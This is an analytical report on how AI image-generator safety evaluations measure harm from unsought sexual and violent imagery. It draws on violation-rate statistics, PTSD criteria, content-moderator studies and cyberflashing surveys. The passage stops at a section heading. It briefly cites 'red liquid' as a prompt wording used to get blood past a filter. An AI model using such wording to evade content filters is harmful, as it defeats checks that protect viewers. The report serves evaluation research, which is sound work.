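# Weighing the harm of unsought sexual and violent imagery in AI evaluations

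## Involuntary exposure and how harm evaluations score it

Involuntary exposure means seeing sexual or violent material without having asked or agreed to see it. It happens when a stranger sends an unwanted nude photograph, a social media feed starts playing footage of a killing, or an innocent search turns up pornography. Research on it goes back more than two decades and mostly concerns news audiences, young internet users and people whose jobs expose them to disturbing images. AI image generators, which turn a written request (a prompt) into a picture, are a newer source because they can return nudity or gore in response to an ordinary prompt.

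Developers and outside researchers test image generators for unsought sexual and violent imagery, and often report the result as the percentage of outputs that broke a content policy. This percentage is useful for comparing versions of a system, but how well it tracks harm to viewers depends on what evaluators count and how psychologists measure that harm.

### Recipient, person depicted and worker

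In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, ran photographs of clothed female classmates through a "nudification" app and shared the resulting fake nudes in messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a catalogue of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. It classes the harm to the girls, who never used the app, as one of dignity and representation, because the harm lay in how the pictures showed them to others.

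Those girls are the people depicted. A classmate who opened the group chat and saw the pictures without wanting to would be a recipient, meaning the person who sees the material. If someone had reported the pictures to a platform, a content moderator (a worker who reviews user material and decides whether to remove it) would have had to look at them too.

An image can harm the person who sees it or the person it depicts, and either harm can occur without the other. A generated picture of a mutilated body may horrify the recipient even though it depicts no real person. If a man requests a fake nude of a colleague and receives it, he has not been exposed involuntarily, but the colleague has been seriously wronged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without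 consent. This figure counts the people depicted and doesn't measure how many others came across such pictures unwillingly.

The worker's position is less clear-cut, because moderators take the job knowing that some of the material will be upsetting but do not choose the individual images. AI testing creates more work of this sort, since somebody often has to look at what the system produced. In *I've Seen Enough*, a study of moderators' mental health, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn of similar risks for people who deliberately provoke AI systems into bad behaviour to find their faults. What follows is mainly about the recipient, but it also discusses moderators because they are the best-studied group of people who see such material in quantity.

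### Degrees of voluntariness

Consent here means the recipient's agreement to see this kind of material at this time. It comes in degrees, listed below roughly from most to least voluntary.

1. An explicit request: an adult asks an image generator for a nude and receives one.
2. A chosen adult setting: someone opens a pornography site and sees pictures there that they did not pick one by one.
3. An ambiguous request: at workshops for *Going PLACES* (2026), a project that had people in the Global South probe image generators for harmful output, the organisers showed what came back for a prompt about a woman kneeling in front of a man. It was a suggestive picture of a partly unclothed woman. The words would fit a nurse tying a patient's shoe equally well.
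4. A benign prompt, which shows no intent to obtain sexual or violent material: OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early version of that generator occasionally producing suggestive pictures when asked for a person enjoying a picnic in the park.
5. Material pushed without any request: a stranger sends a photograph of his genitals to someone's phone, a practice known as cyberflashing.

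The last two are plainly involuntary. Whether the third is involuntary depends on what the person meant, which an evaluator usually cannot know. Consent has limits even in the second, since someone who opens a pornography site has not agreed to watch a murder.

Users can also request graphic imagery in innocent words. OpenAI separates benign prompts from what it calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" used to get blood past a filter. Such a prompt belongs at the top of the list, but a program that checks only the wording might put it near the bottom.

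Surveys of young people make similar distinctions. In *Young People's Intentional and Unintentional Encounters with Internet Pornography in Australia*, Minihan, Burton and colleagues (2025) separated deliberate viewing, accidental viewing, and cases where "Someone sent it to me without asking me", which they labelled non-consensual. The viewer doesn't consent to an accident or an unwanted message, but only the message involves another person who decided to send the material. An unsought image generated from a picnic prompt looks more like the accident.

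Whether exposure is voluntary also depends on the occasion, not the person. *Unwanted and Wanted Exposure to Online Pornography in a National Sample* (Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2007) reports a 2005 telephone survey of American internet users aged 10 to 17. Anyone who had sought out pornography in the past year was placed in a "wanted exposure" group. Of the 203 in that group, 112 had also come across pornography they did not want. An evaluator who treated past interest as ongoing consent would miss those unwanted encounters.

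### From a set of prompts to a violation rate

To evaluate a system's content, evaluators may write adversarial prompts, designed to make the system produce material its policy forbids, or benign prompts, which test whether such material appears unasked. They run each prompt through the system, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, checks each output against a rubric, the written rules for what counts as a violation. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of outputs tested, with each violation counted once.

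OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) is a recent example, though OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6. The company wrote prompts to elicit images that break its policies and used automated labels to sort the results. For the model it calls Sunburst, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% to an unsafe image that the filters blocked, and 1.09% to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. For a companion model, Flare, the last figure was 1.41%.

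Each step shapes the final number. Take the choice of prompts. The overall rate is an average of the category rates, weighted by how many prompts each category has:

overall rate = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … )

where *n* is the number of prompts in a category and *r* its violation rate. Sunburst's rate was 0.52% for sexual content and 2.86% for a category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Had the testers written twice as many sexual prompts with the same results, the overall rate would have fallen without any change to the system.

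Scores also depend on how images are labelled. While building a filter for DALL·E 3, OpenAI first labelled images by whether the prompt looked unsafe, but found that this mislabelled many harmless images because unsafe prompts can produce safe ones. The 2026 card also says its automated labels may contain errors.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) had people rate 1,500 generated images and found harmful content in 89.2% of cases for gore prompts and 47.6% for sexually explicit ones. These figures differ from OpenAI's by nearly two orders of magnitude, but the two evaluations measured different things. The paper tested what a range of models would produce from news captions rewritten to be unsafe, while OpenAI tested what would get through all of a finished product's defences. Neither result shows how often an ordinary user should expect an unwanted image, and OpenAI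 states that its figures do not represent real traffic.

The percentages can also represent very few images. The card's unsafe-image rates for sexual prompts are 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for the previous generation, which would match one, two and four images out of 193. Sunburst's rate would be the same whether its unsafe image showed a bare breast or a rape scene, though the difference would matter a good deal to whoever saw it.

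Suppose two image generators each answer 1,000 prompts, and each shows ten images that break the same policy on nudity and gore, so both have a violation rate of 1%. The first generator's ten images are mildly revealing pictures of adults, shown to adults who had tried several times to get a nude past the filter. The second generator's ten are photorealistic pictures of crushed bodies, shown to twelve-year-olds who wanted an illustration for a school project on road safety.

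The cases differ in severity, consent and vulnerability. Severity is how bad one exposure is for the recipient in intensity, duration and consequences, and vulnerability is a characteristic or circumstance that makes the same exposure more harmful to some recipients. A rate that counts each violation once reflects none of these differences. It also misses accumulation, because the twentieth disturbing image in an evening counts the same as the first. Jiao and colleagues make the related point that a long chatbot exchange can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold.

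### How psychologists measure the harm

To weight one exposure more heavily than another, evaluators would need to measure how exposures affect people. The quickest measure is momentary distress. In *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*, Yamin, Lev-Ari and colleagues (2025) had Israeli volunteers rate their stress from 1 to 5 every day, so they could compare the weeks before and after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Such ratings pick up short reactions that a questionnaire two months later would miss, but their wording needs care. In *It matters what you see*, a review of research on graphic news images, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) point out that rating how negative a picture is differs from reporting how distressed one feels after seeing it.

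An intrusive memory is an unwanted, involuntary image or thought of something a person has seen. Gauthier and colleagues asked moderators how many work-related intrusive memories they had had in the past two weeks, and how distressing the worst one was on a scale from 1 to 7. The two answers can diverge because a person may have dozens of mild memories, or a single one that disrupts their sleep for a week.

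Symptom scales are broader. The PHQ-9, for instance, has nine questions about depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. Researchers often set a cutoff, in this case 10, and describe anyone at or above it as having a probable diagnosis. This reduces the score to a yes or no, so people scoring 9 and 10 are classified differently despite being almost equally unwell. A common scale for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is the 20-item PCL-5, though a PTSD diagnosis requires a qualifying traumatic event as well as symptoms. Pettrich et al. (2025) argue that the PCL-5 cutoff should vary with the population and the purpose, and Health.mil's *Assessment for PTSD* (2024), which is US military guidance, warns against diagnosing anyone on a screening score alone.

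A diagnostic interview is stronger evidence of PTSD than a questionnaire, because a trained interviewer asks about each symptom, what set it off and how far it interferes with the person's life. In its *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5*, the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies calls the structured interview the gold standard. The two methods can give very different results. Gauthier and colleagues assessed 19 American moderators both ways; five scored above the PTSD cutoff on a questionnaire, and interviewers found current PTSD in one.

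Studies in this literature often report Cohen's *d* or relative risk. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, so a *d* of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. Relative risk is the share of one group that has some outcome divided by the share of another group that has it.

Effect sizes and relative risks can look more dramatic than the underlying data. The American moderators had higher interviewer-rated PTSD severity than a comparison group, with a *d* of 1.50, but they averaged under 6 points on an 80-point scale, and the comparison group scored almost zero with hardly any spread. The moderators' relative risk of a current mood disorder was 8.22, based on three cases among 19 moderators and none among 26 comparison workers. The ratio is undefined when the comparison group has no cases, so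 the 8.22 must rest on a statistical adjustment. A single case among the 26 would have made the unadjusted ratio about 4.

### Why PTSD rates mislead for ordinary viewers

PTSD is the best-known psychological injury, but it is hard to use as a yardstick here because the diagnosis requires a specific kind of event. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. SAMHSA's *Trauma-Informed Care in Behavioral Health Services* (2014) reprints the full criteria, which allow four routes of exposure: experiencing the event, witnessing it in person, learning that it happened to a close relative or friend, and repeated or extreme exposure to its details. A note to the fourth route excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures "unless this exposure is work related". Symptoms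 must also last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment.

If a moderator and a teenager watch the same execution videos for weeks and have nightmares for the next two months, only the moderator can qualify for the diagnosis. An unwanted picture of a naked adult fails the first requirement in any medium because it shows no violence. Generated gore is also an odd case because no one actually died.

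Clinicians disagree about the rule. Shoval-Zuckerman and Horesh (2025), in *The DSM-5 exclusion of media exposure to traumatic events*, want the media exclusion removed, citing the uncensored footage that millions saw after 7 October. Herz (2026), in *Rethinking trauma in an age of total visibility*, agrees that the current criteria leave out people with real symptoms, but acknowledges the concern that a wider definition would dilute the diagnosis. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 already requires only "threatening or horrific events", according to *Interrater reliability of the DSM-5 and ICD-11 Criterion A for PTSD*. *Does requiring trauma exposure affect rates of ICD-11 PTSD and complex PTSD?* (2021) offers some empirical support for loosening the rule, noting little evidence that PTSD follows qualifying events more often than other stressors.

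Until the DSM-5's event rule changes, a PTSD rate for people who saw something only on a screen, outside work, is hard to interpret. Researchers who apply the rule strictly will get a rate of zero, however badly people feel, and those who set it aside will get a number that can be mistaken for a rate of diagnosed PTSD. Yamin and colleagues reported PTSD in 22.9 to 36.0% of Israelis seven to eight weeks after the attacks, among people who had not been injured or abducted and whose immediate families were also unharmed. They acknowledge that a diagnosis requires a clinician's interview and that their definition of indirect exposure differs from the manual's. Their participants were also living in a country at war, so the videos cannot account for all of the distress.

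An AI evaluation that counted only PTSD would ignore most of the harm an unwanted image could do to ordinary users, because a PTSD diagnosis requires a qualifying traumatic event. Researchers can measure distress, intrusive memories, lost sleep and avoidance whether or not such an event occurred, and can compare them across content moderators, news viewers and people who got a violent or sexual image after asking a generator for a picnic scene.

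## Studies of content moderators

Content moderators look at more disturbing imagery than almost any other workers. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) cites press reports of daily quotas between 100 and 1,000 items, and of one platform that gave its moderators 15 seconds for each of 900 videos. Few users of an image generator will see that many unwanted images. Moderators' symptoms are still a natural place to start, because an effect that doesn't appear at this volume would be hard to believe at a lower one.

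### Symptoms that moderators describe

*The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people from eight countries whose full-time jobs included moderating child sexual abuse material. Some had intrusive thoughts of images from work during sex with their partners and had to stop. Being around children set off similar thoughts, and a couple of the moderators had begun avoiding children, especially when a child might get upset. Others slept badly or had become suspicious of men in general.

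Most of the moderators learned over the first few months to shut down emotionally, and one tried to think of the material as a TV series. But one dog owner never got used to bestiality, and some found text worse than pictures. So how severe an image is depends partly on the viewer, even among people doing the same job. Another moderator noticed that staff turnover was higher in the worst queues than in those for bullying, election misinformation or adult nudity. This is one person's impression, but none of the surveys discussed below compares the effects of different types of content.

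Several of the 11 moderators first said that the work had not affected them, then described ways it had when the interviewers probed. Spence and Bifulco suggest that people who agreed to do the job may feel they have no right to complain. If so, questionnaires could undercount the harm. But probing can also lead people to blame their work for ordinary bad nights, and the interviewers asked no diagnostic questions that would help distinguish these from harm caused by the work.

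*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a more clear-cut case from a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona. A 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history developed PTSD after five years of moderating material that included sexual assault and child abuse. For a year she had daily panic attacks, intrusive images and nightmares, and she avoided her son. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. The case shows how ill a moderator can become, but one patient is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

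### Questionnaire scores and interview diagnoses

Gauthier and colleagues made the most careful attempt to count cases, in two studies funded by Microsoft. In the first, 166 moderators filled in questionnaires. The researchers recruited them through contractors affiliated with a major technology company, targeting India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Nine in ten handled pornographic or otherwise explicit content, and about two-thirds handled child abuse content. On average, they reported 13 work-related intrusive memories in the previous two weeks and rated the worst at 3.8 out of 7 for distress.

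Nearly half of the moderators (48.5%) scored above the cutoff for probable depression, and 68.7% reported at least moderate physical symptoms such as headaches and stomach trouble. Forty-three people passed the PTSD cutoff, which is 25.9% of all 166 participants but 47.8% of the 90 who reported a traumatic event of the kind the diagnosis requires. The paper mistakenly describes the higher figure as "approximately half the sample". The questionnaire asked about trauma at any time in a person's life, so the event behind a high score may have been unrelated to moderation.

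The second study is smaller but better designed. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area, the same ones mentioned earlier, with 26 technical support workers and data labelers of similar age, income and working hours, who did not expect to see distressing content. Five of the moderators (26.3%) reached the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed only one. In the comparison group, four (15.4%) reached the cutoff and interviewers diagnosed nobody. The difference between the groups' questionnaire results was not statistically significant.

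A gap like this is normal, since an interviewer checks more than the number of symptoms. But the interviews don't show that PTSD is rare among moderators, because one case among 19 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%.

The difference in interviewer-rated severity, the *d* of 1.50, gets most of its size from the way the interviewers scored the comparison group. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had seen work material that could count as one, but only one comparison worker had, even though 17 of the 26 had reported a qualifying trauma of some kind on the questionnaire. The interviews therefore seem to have concentrated on trauma from work, which left nearly everyone in the comparison group at zero. The calculation is roughly:

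*d* ≈ (5.61 − 0.04) / 3.65 ≈ 1.5

The 3.65 combines standard deviations of 5.16 among moderators and only 0.20 in the comparison group. If the comparison group had varied as much as the moderators, the same difference would have given a *d* of about 1.1. On the self-report questionnaire, where everyone could score, moderators averaged 16.1 and the comparison group 10.4, and the difference was again not significant.

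Three months later, the interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as worse than the comparison group's (*d* = 1.21) and again diagnosed one case. The moderators also reported about 11 work-related intrusive memories in two weeks, compared with about four in the comparison group, although the two groups had not differed on this measure at the start. The earlier differences in depression and physical symptoms were no longer significant. Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. Hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group at the start (38.5% against 10.5%). The American results are reasonable evidence that mild trauma symptoms are more common among moderators than among similar workers, but weaker evidence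 that depression is.

### Distress at one company and across Africa

Surveys of general distress cover more people but give less detail. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) received answers from 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at a company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. The moderators completed the CORE-10, a ten-question survey about the past week, scored out of 40. Of those who answered, 24.4% were in moderate-to-severe distress, and a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

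An earlier anonymous online survey by the same research group, open to anyone who identified as a moderator, produced higher figures, with 34.6% in moderate-to-severe distress and 47.6% scoring 13 or more. Distressed people may have been more likely to respond. But respondents had also been in the job for more than four years on average, compared with 21 months at the company, which could equally explain the difference. The company survey's 80% response rate makes it the better guide to that company's workforce, but it covers only one company, which had designed a wellbeing service specifically for its moderators. Half of the staff who had moved there from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

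Moderators in Africa seem to be much more distressed. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 countries, most of whom had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok for outsourcing firms. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 at the company Spence and DeMarco studied. The share counted as distressed was 55%, against 24.4% at that company, but these percentages understate the gap because only the 24.4% includes people in moderate distress.

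The 15 people whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed described conditions that would be distressing in any job. Recruiters had advertised the work as customer service or translation. Employers had let work permits expire, which left one man afraid of meeting the police. Several moderators believed that company counsellors reported their conversations to managers. The survey sample may also over-represent the unhappiest workers, because the researchers recruited through moderators' own online groups and 62% of respondents had already left the job. The survey is good evidence of serious distress in this group, but it cannot show how much of the difference from other regions is due to the images, the employers or the way respondents were recruited.

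It isn't clear how to interpret the lower distress scores. Spence and DeMarco compare their moderators with a general-population average of 4.7 on the CORE-10, while Abdelkadir and colleagues give that average as 9.9. The moderators at the entertainment company scored more than twice the first figure but barely above the second. Neither survey had a matched comparison group that could resolve this.

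Translation and culture add to the uncertainty. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 validation studies, all from related occupations. In those studies, researchers had tested the leading burnout scale in 23 languages but a widely used scale for secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms that come from other people's suffering) in only three. The secondary traumatic stress scale also assumes that workers can choose their cases, which many moderators cannot.

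### Exposure, coping and working conditions

If disturbing images cause the distress, people who see more of them should generally be worse off. The surveys disagree about whether they are.

Spence and DeMarco asked moderators how often they saw content that they found distressing. The 46 who saw it daily scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but the differences imply that the other two groups were only about 0.2 points apart. Scores therefore seem to rise mainly at daily exposure, rather than steadily with frequency. Sixteen of the daily viewers scored in the healthy or low range.

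In the African survey, distress rose by 0.9 points for each step on a seven-point scale of exposure frequency, or about 5.4 points from the bottom of the scale to the top. Neither survey found a link between frequency and general wellbeing, which the researchers measured separately.

Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of hours a day moderators reported sorting potentially distressing material did not significantly predict PTSD symptoms or depression in either sample. This contradiction is weaker than it first appears, for a few reasons.

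- Frequency and hours are different quantities. Someone who sees one horrible video every day and someone who sees them for four hours every day both count as daily viewers, but only the second has a high number of hours.
- Most of the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' samples spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, possibly because employers capped it. With so little variation, an effect of hours would be hard to detect. The authors themselves say that a stronger relationship might appear at higher exposure.
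- The statistical model that tested hours also included the number of intrusive memories and how distressing they were. If longer hours cause more intrusive memories, holding those memories constant hides part of the harm that the hours do.
- The estimate was imprecise. In the international sample, each extra hour went with 0.64 more points of PTSD severity, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.64 to an increase of 1.91.

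Some of the link could also run from distress to reported exposure. Spence and DeMarco asked about content that people *found* distressing, so a moderator who was already depressed might have been upset by more of what they saw and reported more frequent exposure. Answers to Gauthier and colleagues' question about hours depend less on how the person reacts.

People who see distressing material every day are probably worse off than those who see it occasionally, but it is still unknown whether a third or fourth hour in the same day adds much harm. None of these surveys recorded how bad the individual images were, so they are almost no help in deciding how much more a beheading should count than a nude.

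Other factors predicted symptoms more strongly than hours did. The strongest in Gauthier and colleagues' data was the frequency of negative automatic thoughts, such as "I'm a loser". In the international sample, a moderator one standard deviation higher on these thoughts scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on depression, while the corresponding figure for hours was 0.10. This comparison overstates how well the thoughts predict depression, because thinking of oneself as a failure is itself a symptom on the depression questionnaire. Negative thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later, but the model did not adjust for people's initial symptoms, so the association may only reflect some people being unwell on both occasions.

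Avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking to forget, was associated with worse symptoms in studies by Gauthier and colleagues and by Spence and DeMarco. The direction of causation is again uncertain, since worse symptoms could also lead people to use avoidant coping.

The evidence on working conditions is more persuasive because it comes from several kinds of research. Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness had higher depression scores in both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples. At Spence and DeMarco's company, those who doubted the confidentiality of the wellbeing service were more distressed, and the African interviews show how such doubts arise. OSHwiki, a reference site run by the European Union's workplace safety agency, likewise attributes the risk to traumatic content, algorithmic management and insecure work together. At least some of the harm to moderators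 therefore comes from their working conditions rather than the content they view.

### Missing baselines and departed workers

None of these studies tested people before they began moderating. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that pre-existing differences between moderators and other workers could explain their results. People who take the job may have fewer alternatives or more money worries, for instance, and either could raise their distress scores. Selection can also lower the scores, if the people who apply and stay are unusually hard to upset.

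Surveys of current staff miss the people who left, who seem to have been worse off. Spence and Bifulco suspected that moderators who could not detach from the material soon left, and their interviewees said that colleagues often quit when they had children or planned to. Among TikTok moderators in the African survey, the 34 who had left averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, compared with 17.2 for the 44 still working. Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting trauma. Unemployment may explain part of the difference, because former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

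Departures matter most for studies that follow moderators over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs over 18 months while the company gave them resilience training. All the authors work for TaskUs, which developed the programme. The study began with 311 people in their first three months on the job, and 131 completed a survey after 11 to 16 months. Average secondary traumatic stress rose only from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

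The paper calls the stable trauma scores a critical finding that underlines the programme's protective effect, but rightly concedes elsewhere that it cannot show cause without a control group. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological resilience before hiring them, and the first measurement came after people had started work. The published averages imply that the 180 people missing from the last survey had also begun with somewhat higher stress, scoring about 21.8 compared with 20.2 for the 131 who remained. Some of the 180 may have joined too late to reach that survey or chosen not to answer it, and the paper could not establish which. Among those who remained, the score rose by about one point, too little to be statistically significant. The study is mildly reassuring about screened, supported moderators who stay for a year or so, but provides little evidence about others.

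### Diagnoses and lawsuits

In December 2024 the Guardian reported, in a passage that Abdelkadir and colleagues quote, that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. Clinicians made these diagnoses for litigation. They are stronger evidence than questionnaire scores that these individuals were ill, but they can't be used to estimate the rate among moderators in general, because people who believe a job has harmed them are more likely to sue. The moderators also had a financial interest in the outcome, which doesn't make the diagnoses false but is a reason to want an independent assessment of moderators who are not suing.

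Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators, but this was a settlement, so no court decided who was right. Spence and DeMarco report that a court in Spain ruled that a moderator's mental illness was due to the work, but such a ruling concerns one person's history.

Litigation can also change who is available to study. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that Meta moved its African moderation work to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, and that conditions there are worse. Abdelkadir and colleagues did not recruit current Meta moderators because the company might be watching them closely, so all 49 Meta moderators in their survey had left the job. These moderators were more distressed than the TikTok moderators, but it is impossible to tell whether the difference reflects the platform or their having left.

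### AI data workers and red-teamers

Some moderation firms also do safety work for AI companies. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, through a contractor that also moderated Facebook. This work is so similar to moderation that similar symptoms would not be surprising, although the workers labelled text rather than images.

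Red-teamers, who probe AI systems for faults, are a less certain case. Gauthier and colleagues' warning about them is an extrapolation, because neither of their two studies included any red-teamers. The comparison group did include data labelers, but Gauthier and colleagues chose them because their work was not supposed to involve distressing content. The group's low interview scores are therefore not evidence that labeling toxic material is safe.

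A red-teamer differs from a moderator in at least two ways that could matter. The red-teamer writes the prompt and so has some idea of what may come back, and a generated image need not show anything that happened to a real person. Some moderators already cope by telling themselves that what they see isn't real, so knowing that an image is generated might help. But Gonzalez and Matias point out that people who review material for AI safety may not know that it is generated. Researchers could test whether this knowledge protects reviewers by comparing those who have it with those who don't.

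### What carries over to users

The rates of illness in these studies, including the 25.9% questionnaire rate, should not be used to estimate how many AI users would become ill from unsought imagery. Part of moderators' distress comes from quotas, low pay, insecure contracts and managers they don't trust, none of which affects someone who asks for a picture of a picnic and gets an obscene one. A moderator who handles 500 items a day also sees more flagged material in one shift than such a user is likely to see in years.

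However, a single image may harm a user at least as much as it harms a moderator. Moderators generally know what the job involves, some employers screen them for resilience, and many learn to detach over several months. A user has no such preparation. The closest thing to surprise in the moderator studies is the experience of African workers who learned what the job was only after accepting it. One of them said that he and his colleagues "were deceived and tricked". These workers score badly, but they differ from other moderators in too many ways to isolate the effect of surprise.

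Users can usually close the window as soon as they see a disturbing image, but moderators have to examine it closely enough to classify it. One of the African moderators said that a tool for greying out parts of images was little use, because hiding the details made it easy to miss a violation and lose accuracy points.

The scales used in this research would also miss much of the effect of a single image. The CORE-10 measures how a person has felt over the past week, across anxiety, depression, physical problems and everyday functioning. Someone could be badly shaken by an image on Monday, remember it twice on Wednesday and still get a normal score on Friday. Spence and DeMarco find little difference between moderators who see distressing content weekly or monthly and those who see it less often. This offers some reassurance about lasting distress, but it is hardly evidence about the shock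 of one picture.

The pattern of moderators' symptoms probably applies to users better than the rates do. Moderators describe particular images that come back to them in particular situations, and they differ a good deal in what upsets them. There is no obvious reason either should be true only of people who are paid to look, so an evaluator could ask users about both to find out whether an unwanted image had harmed them. The link between daily exposure and distress is also relevant to someone whose feed or chatbot keeps producing such material. It is a reason to record how often the same person sees it, which a violation rate doesn't measure, but the evidence is too thin to say how much the tenth image should count compared with the first.

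## Surveys of adults sent unwanted sexual images

A user who asks an image generator for a picnic scene and gets a nude has more in common with people who experience cyberflashing than with content moderators. People who are cyberflashed never agreed to see such material, and they tend to see one picture at a time. But someone decided to send them the picture, and some of the harm may depend on the sender.

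### How many adults receive them

Durham University (2026) published the best recent figures, from a representative survey of more than 4,000 UK adults. 23% of women and 8% of men said they had ever experienced cyberflashing. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the figures were 45% and 15%. Lifetime figures normally rise with age because older people have had more years to receive such images. The higher figures among young adults suggest that the practice is fairly new and aimed mostly at young women, though older women may also have forgotten some incidents.

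The polling company YouGov asked a narrower question in 2024, the year cyberflashing became a crime in England and Wales. It found that 36% of women under 40 had received an unsolicited sexual photo from someone other than a dating, sexual or romantic partner, and 8% had received one in the past 12 months. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, repeated the 8% figure in *Tech firms must do more to block unwanted sexual images* (2026) but left out the age limit, so the figure reads as if it applied to all women.

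Other surveys give higher figures. Durán and Rodríguez-Domínguez (2022), in *Sending of Unwanted Dick Pics as a Modality of Sexual Cyber-Violence*, surveyed 347 Spanish women aged 18 to 30 and found that 48.1% had received an unsolicited penis picture from a man they didn't know. In the United States, Alexandra Marcotte of the Kinsey Institute and her colleagues analysed answers from 2,045 single women and 298 single gay or bisexual men. Dolan (2020), in *New research uncovers women’s and men’s reactions to receiving unsolicited dick pics*, reports that almost half of the women and 80% of the men had received a penis picture, and that about nine in ten of those recipients had received one without asking. Multiplying these shares gives roughly 45% of all the women and 70% of all the men who had received an unsolicited picture.

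These estimates differ for several reasons besides the country:

- Age matters a great deal. The Spanish figure of 48.1% is close to the 45% for the youngest women in the UK survey.
- The American respondents were all single and had agreed to answer questions about sex. Single people are more likely to use dating apps, where many of these pictures circulate.
- The questions cover different pictures. In 2018, YouGov found that 15% of British men had received an unsolicited sexual photo from someone who wasn't a partner, nearly twice the 8% in the recent UK survey. Durham University describes cyberflashing as generally involving a penis, whereas YouGov's wording would also cover a topless photo from a woman.
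- Some questions include a good deal besides pictures. City St George’s, University of London, reports that 27% of 641 women journalists, activists and human rights defenders were targeted with unsolicited advances, a category that includes unwanted intimate images but also sexual innuendo.

Recruitment can distort the numbers even more. In *Cyber-located Sexual Violence in Ireland* (Hayman, 2026), 88% of respondents aged 18 to 24 had experienced cyberflashing through direct messages on social media. But all 281 women in the survey had already experienced some form of sexual violence online, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how common cyberflashing is among Irish women in general.

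### Disgust, amusement and who is asked

Marcotte and her colleagues gave people who had received unsolicited pictures a list of possible reactions and let them choose as many as applied. Lehmiller (2020), in *How Many People Have Ever Received an Unsolicited Dick Pic*, gives the results:

| Reaction | Women | Gay and bisexual men |
|---|---|---|
| Grossed out | 49% | 13% |
| Disrespected | 46% | 14% |
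| Violated | 28% | 3% |
| Confused | 19% | 14% |
| Entertained | 16% | 44% |
| Curious | 11% | 41% |
| Aroused | 8% | 34% |
| Bored | 8% | 8% |
| Flattered | 7% | 28% |
| Sad | 6% | 4% |

The two groups had nearly opposite reactions. About a quarter of the women (26%) chose at least one positive reaction, and about a quarter of the men chose at least one negative one. The percentages in each column total about 200%, so people chose about two reactions each on average, and some of the women who were entertained may well have been disgusted too. The women's reactions also varied with sexual orientation. None of the lesbians reported arousal, and lesbians were generally more likely than other women to feel grossed out or violated, but they were twice as likely as heterosexual women to feel flattered.

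The groups in the table differ in more than gender, so it is not a simple comparison of how women and men react to the same picture. Gay and bisexual men may get many of these pictures on apps where exchanging them is routine, from men they might want to meet, and they may have less reason to physically fear the sender. Heterosexual men would have been a useful comparison because they too would mostly not want the picture, but a technical fault in the survey lost their answers.

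The checklist is also crude. It covers any unsolicited picture a person has ever received and doesn't measure how strong the feeling was or how long it lasted. A woman who grimaced at a picture eight years ago and one who felt sick for an evening last month would both count as grossed out.

Disgust is prominent in recipients' accounts even when researchers don't suggest it. For a pilot study in *Liking You Doesn’t Mean I Want Your Dickpic*, Vizcaíno-Cuenca, Carretero-Dios and Romero-Sánchez (2026) asked 92 Spanish women who had received an unsolicited sexual image to describe what happened in their own words. Among those who mentioned their feelings, 58.8% described rejection or displeasure and 43.1% disgust. According to the paper, 44.6% of the women, or 41, described feelings, but the other two percentages match whole numbers of women only if the total was 51. Either way, the sample is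 small, and the women had volunteered for a survey about sexual experiences on social media.

Together, these results show that disgust or displeasure is a common immediate reaction among women, but not that it is universal or usually severe.

### Imagined pictures

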